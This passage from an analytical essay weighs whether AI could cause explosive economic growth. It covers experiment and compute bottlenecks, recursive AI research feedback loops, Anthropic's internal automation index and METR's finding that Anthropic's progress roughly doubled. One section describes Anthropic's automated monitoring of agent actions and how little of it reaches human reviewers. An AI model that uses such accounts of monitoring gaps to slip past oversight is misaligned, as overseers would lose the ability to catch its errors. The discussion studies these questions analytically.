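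All these estimates describe what happens after full automation. Binder acknowledges this and says that forecasts of slow growth may be right if they are really forecasts that full automation will not happen. The calculation is good evidence that the activities could feed one another quickly, but it assumes that machines can do all the work.

### Waiting for experiments

Even if machines did everything, they might have to wait for results. Benjamin Jones, a coauthor of Aghion, Jones and Jones, raised this objection in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Any set of facts fits infinitely many theories, so scientists need new facts to choose between them, and gathering facts takes time however fast anyone thinks. If an AI needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories, Jones writes, "we would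 have to wait quite a while for the result".

Davidson does not address this point directly in his replies. He argues that AI could raise incomes a lot before bottlenecks mattered, for instance by giving everyone expert advice and guiding workers in real time. He and Jones could not agree on how much. If AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, Jones expects income to rise by 50%, while Davidson expects it to quadruple. They differ because Davidson's calculation sets σ at two thirds, whereas Jones's figure would require a σ of about 0.37. Jones does accept that 30% growth is more plausible for a decade than permanently.

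Clancy and Besiroglu discuss the delay in more detail. Clancy observes that researchers theorise, test and revise, and that the tests involve waiting for diseases to progress or for rockets to be built and blown up. Besiroglu answers that a much richer economy could run many tests at once. Engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs together instead of launching one, studying the wreckage and launching a new design the next year. They could also plan experiments better and replace some with simulations. Clancy finds this speculative and expects many small obstacles to add up, even if none is decisive.

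Besiroglu's answer is strong where researchers can list the possibilities in advance, but weaker where each experiment depends on the last. A hundred rockets launched together cannot include a design that engineers would think of only after seeing those hundred fail. The speedup from AI also depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for results. AI that did everything else instantly would finish a ten-year project five times as fast if two of those years were spent waiting, but only 1.25 times as fast if eight were. Waiting would barely limit progress in mathematics, while research on ageing might gain little until someone found a substitute for watching animals grow old.

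More broadly, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about what history shows. Clancy points out that growth stayed at about 2% a year through a century of automation. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines took over small segments of production, whereas general AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth after the deployment of such AI at 10–20%. Besiroglu started at 65% and ended up recommending an estimate between 25% and 75%.

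The objection about experiments mostly doesn't apply to Karnofsky's industrial loop, because an economy can grow by copying machines that already work. It does apply to his digital people, unless simulation can replace much of neuroscience.

### AI research on its own

Some researchers think an even smaller set of activities would be enough. AI would only have to automate AI research, and the improved AI would then work out robotics and everything else. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a prediction of this kind, in which automated AI engineers solve "all the remaining bottlenecks".

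The mechanism is a software feedback loop. AI systems find better algorithms, which allow the same chips to run more or smarter AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms, all without building new factories. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the loop can sustain itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Past data suggest that it may well do so, but they do not rule out a smaller improvement.

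However, AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million new researchers may simply wait for their turn. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed of improvement as

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, which grows with A because better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers. θ is a constant, φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. F combines K and L with an elasticity of substitution σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for the fixed supply of chips, and progress explodes if φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits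 F, so progress explodes only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate is 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive. When they count these experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate is −0.10, in effect zero, which would mean that no number of researchers could make up for missing experiments.

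So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions. Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption amounts to holding the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

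Later models have not resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lets the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrink as AI improves, so the loop can start before AI research is fully automated, but it leaves out the shortage of computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that computing could also be too scarce to run the AI researchers or train the models they design. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate fully automating software research and just 5% of other sectors. This produces a singularity within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, but how fast it will advance is disputed.

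A loop that is easy to start may also be less likely to keep progress accelerating. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note, puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% for the software loop, 65% for a loop through better chip technology and 80% for one through making more chips. The loop most likely to last therefore needs factories and their whole supply chain.

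### Automating broadly instead

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to bring explosive growth eventually, but not by automating only a few activities. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that a software loop would probably fizzle out. If σ between researchers and experiments were 0.7, as one study found for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, the loop would stop before algorithms became ten times as efficient. AI companies would then need more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

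They also think that research matters less to growth than people assume. They estimate that spending on research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They don't expect AI to automate research first, either. They list 14 tasks of medical scientists and judge that six require only abstract reasoning, and just one of those six is among the five most important tasks. They argue that by the time AI could handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and run a study, it could also do most ordinary jobs. Karnofsky saw a solid chance that AI would automate research before it could do most ordinary jobs.

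The productivity figures are less damaging to Karnofsky's argument than they look, because they measure what scarce human researchers contributed. Erdil and Barnett agree that automating research alone would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their list of tasks is better evidence, though they guessed the labels, and some of the tasks they exclude, such as planning studies, involve no physical work. Their point about chips is the most serious, because it applies to Karnofsky's industrial loop as well as to software. If they are right, AI will have displaced workers across many industries before science speeds up much, and governments will have had years to react.

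## How much of research is automated in late 2026, and how much faster it goes

The best evidence on how much of research is automated comes from AI research, because AI companies keep detailed records of what their staff and models do. Most of the published figures are about Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that measures how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish such measures regularly. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. At level 0 AI plays no part in a task, and at the middle levels it assists people or collaborates with them. At level 4 AI leads, doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while people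 only supervise. At level 5 it works with no human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of automation. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

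A model's ratings of its own contribution deserve some suspicion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The choice of records may matter as much as the choice of rater, because Slack messages and work logs may omit a decision made over lunch to drop a line of research. The index also counts only the tasks that Anthropic's researchers have today, so its percentages aren't comparable with Jones and Tonetti's 81%, which counts from 1950.

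Anthropic has also automated most of its safety monitoring. One system checks what AI agents are about to do, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another flags about 100,000 records of finished work each week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A company can apparently ease this kind of human bottleneck whenever it likes by having people review less, but it then relies on machines to detect when something has gone wrong.

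The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding used to fill half of an engineer's day and now takes an eighth as long. The engineer would finish the same day's work about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, so any larger gain has to come from speeding up the other half of the job.

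### METR's assessment

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed-up directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though only on well-specified tasks.

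The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

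METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast under the main estimate and about 1.3 times as fast under the lower one. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR was less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger part.

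METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on Karnofsky's worry, but outsiders cannot check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, and takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

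Anthropic's interests could bias its estimates in either direction. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the report appeared in the same month as Anthropic's initial public offering, in which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Three months earlier, Anthropic's public statements had understated the speedup. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in a private report it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private report.

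A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a threshold. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. So Anthropic had a reason to understate the speed-up, as well as a reason to overstate it to impress investors. The result also surprised people with no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

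People at Anthropic are still involved in every kind of task that the index covers, yet progress seems to have sped up considerably. Together, the index and the assessment suggest that partial automation can speed up AI research. This makes it hard to defend a reading of Karnofsky's argument on which research keeps moving at human speed until AI does all of it.

Neither source offers much evidence about automating the last few per cent of research. In the task model in Aghion and colleagues' paper, progress also speeds up while the automated share is rising, then returns to its old pace if the share stops short of 100%. One year of doubled progress, in which AI went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it, fits that pattern as well as the start of an explosion.

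### From automated tasks to an automated process

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the explosion is the more likely reading. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument starts from the doubled pace and works backwards to how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Computing power did not grow faster than before, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. (Three is the exact answer if each had contributed half of the earlier progress.)
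2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, progress rises only with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure has to be higher still, at maybe ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. If better models speed up researchers further, and the researchers then build still better models, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

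The second step is the weakest, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of that elasticity were 2.58 and roughly zero. METR's finding has some bearing on which is right. If experiments limited progress as strictly as the estimate near zero implies, extra labour from AI could hardly have doubled the pace. Either that estimate is too pessimistic, or AI has found ways to get more out of each experiment, or METR is wrong about the pace or its cause. Cotra's numbers also imply a large bottleneck, because a tenfold increase in what researchers can do has only doubled progress.

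Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a similar extrapolation from Anthropic's index. He says that if the trend continues, Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, and AI research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The index has risen steeply at level 4, but at level 5, where people are no longer involved, it was zero in August, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

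Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects even a steep rise at level 4 to change less than it might suggest. In a comment on the index, he argues that delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process and making faster progress are different things, and that people keep inferring one from another. Software is the main precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. In 2025 many people had expected output to explode and programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote that much of the code.

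The reason, on this account, is that AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People are left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes an analysis that says this work in software consists of deciding what to build, checking the result and answering for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. Willison finds that AI already helps with deciding and checking, but that the value of the work still depends on his own understanding. If Narayanan is right, AI could reach level 5 on every task in Anthropic's index and researchers would still determine how fast research goes.

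Narayanan also doubts that faster work adds up to faster progress. Individual scientists have become more productive for decades, while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. If everyone consults the same few models, their ideas may also grow more alike. But METR's evidence on AI progress counts somewhat against him, because it measures how good the models are instead of how much code people write. The software precedent would have suggested a much smaller gain.

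In a keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that AI that improves itself deserves to be taken seriously, but that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also thinks the human bottleneck is desirable because it keeps people in control, and suggests that governments should regulate attempts to remove it. Whether the last few per cent of research is automated would then be partly a political choice.

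Narayanan's team has tested AI agents on open-ended research. In the comment on the index, he reports that the agents showed limitations in creativity and judgement, which the work between tasks presumably requires. He gives these results little weight because AI may soon overcome the limitations.

METR's figures are a poor guide to such skills. Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so twice the progress on benchmarks need not mean twice the progress in research ability. But tests by outsiders may understate what AI can do inside the companies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and can run them with far more computing power.

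### Ideas, experiments and clearance

Karnofsky's examples, of AI that can propose experiments but not run them or get them cleared, came from science in general.

Proposing ideas no longer looks like the obstacle, at least in mathematics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests decide which changes to keep. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad problems already had solutions, so the matrix result is better evidence that AI can propose new ideas. Both results are more than a year old,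 and AI has improved a good deal since.

Mathematics is the easiest case for Karnofsky's argument, because a computer can check a proof within hours and nobody has to build anything or wait for anything to grow. It shows how fast a science can move when almost every step runs on a computer, but most sciences have a slower step later in the process.

Laboratory testing limits what faster thinking can achieve. Suppose AI saves a biologist one working day in five. The biologist then does the same work 1.25 times as fast and can use the saved day to develop more hypotheses, but these lead to more results only if the laboratory has time to test them.

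Automated laboratories could shorten the queue. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described one in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen 40%. People still prepared the reagents and loaded the machines.

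So AI can now run some experiments, and Karnofsky's example, as he stated it, is out of date. But this experiment suited robots unusually well because every mixture required the same few movements, thousands of mixtures fitted on small plastic plates, and each reaction finished within hours. A laboratory that studies ageing in mice could automate the feeding and weighing, but it would still have to wait for the mice to age.

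Drug development shows what happens after the laboratory work. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule, rentosertib, to block it. This work took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. Healthy volunteers took the drug in 2022, patients began taking it in 2023, and *Nature Medicine* published the trial results in June 2025. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging for a small trial, but the drug still needed larger trials before regulators could approve it for general use.

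If AI had designed the molecule overnight, it would have saved only about a quarter of the time between the start of the project and those results. The regulator's paperwork was probably not the main cause of delay either. Patients took the drug for just 12 weeks, so most of the two years between the first dose and publication went on finding patients, following them up, and analysing and publishing the data. AI could speed up some of that, but it cannot make a rare disease more common, and only governments can change the rule that small trials must come before large ones.

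### Economic growth

None of this has visibly sped up economic growth so far. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, American output grew by 2.8% in 2024 and by a little over 2% in 2025, which is ordinary for recent decades. Part of the growth in 2025 came from building data centres for AI, which would have counted towards GDP even if the AI were useless.

These figures come too early to be more than weak evidence against Karnofsky. METR dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, and the full-year figure for 2026 will not appear until early 2027. An unremarkable 2026 is also consistent with both growth simulations, including the one in which AI eventually automates everything. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario is easier to test, because growth passes 6% by 2030 in that scenario.
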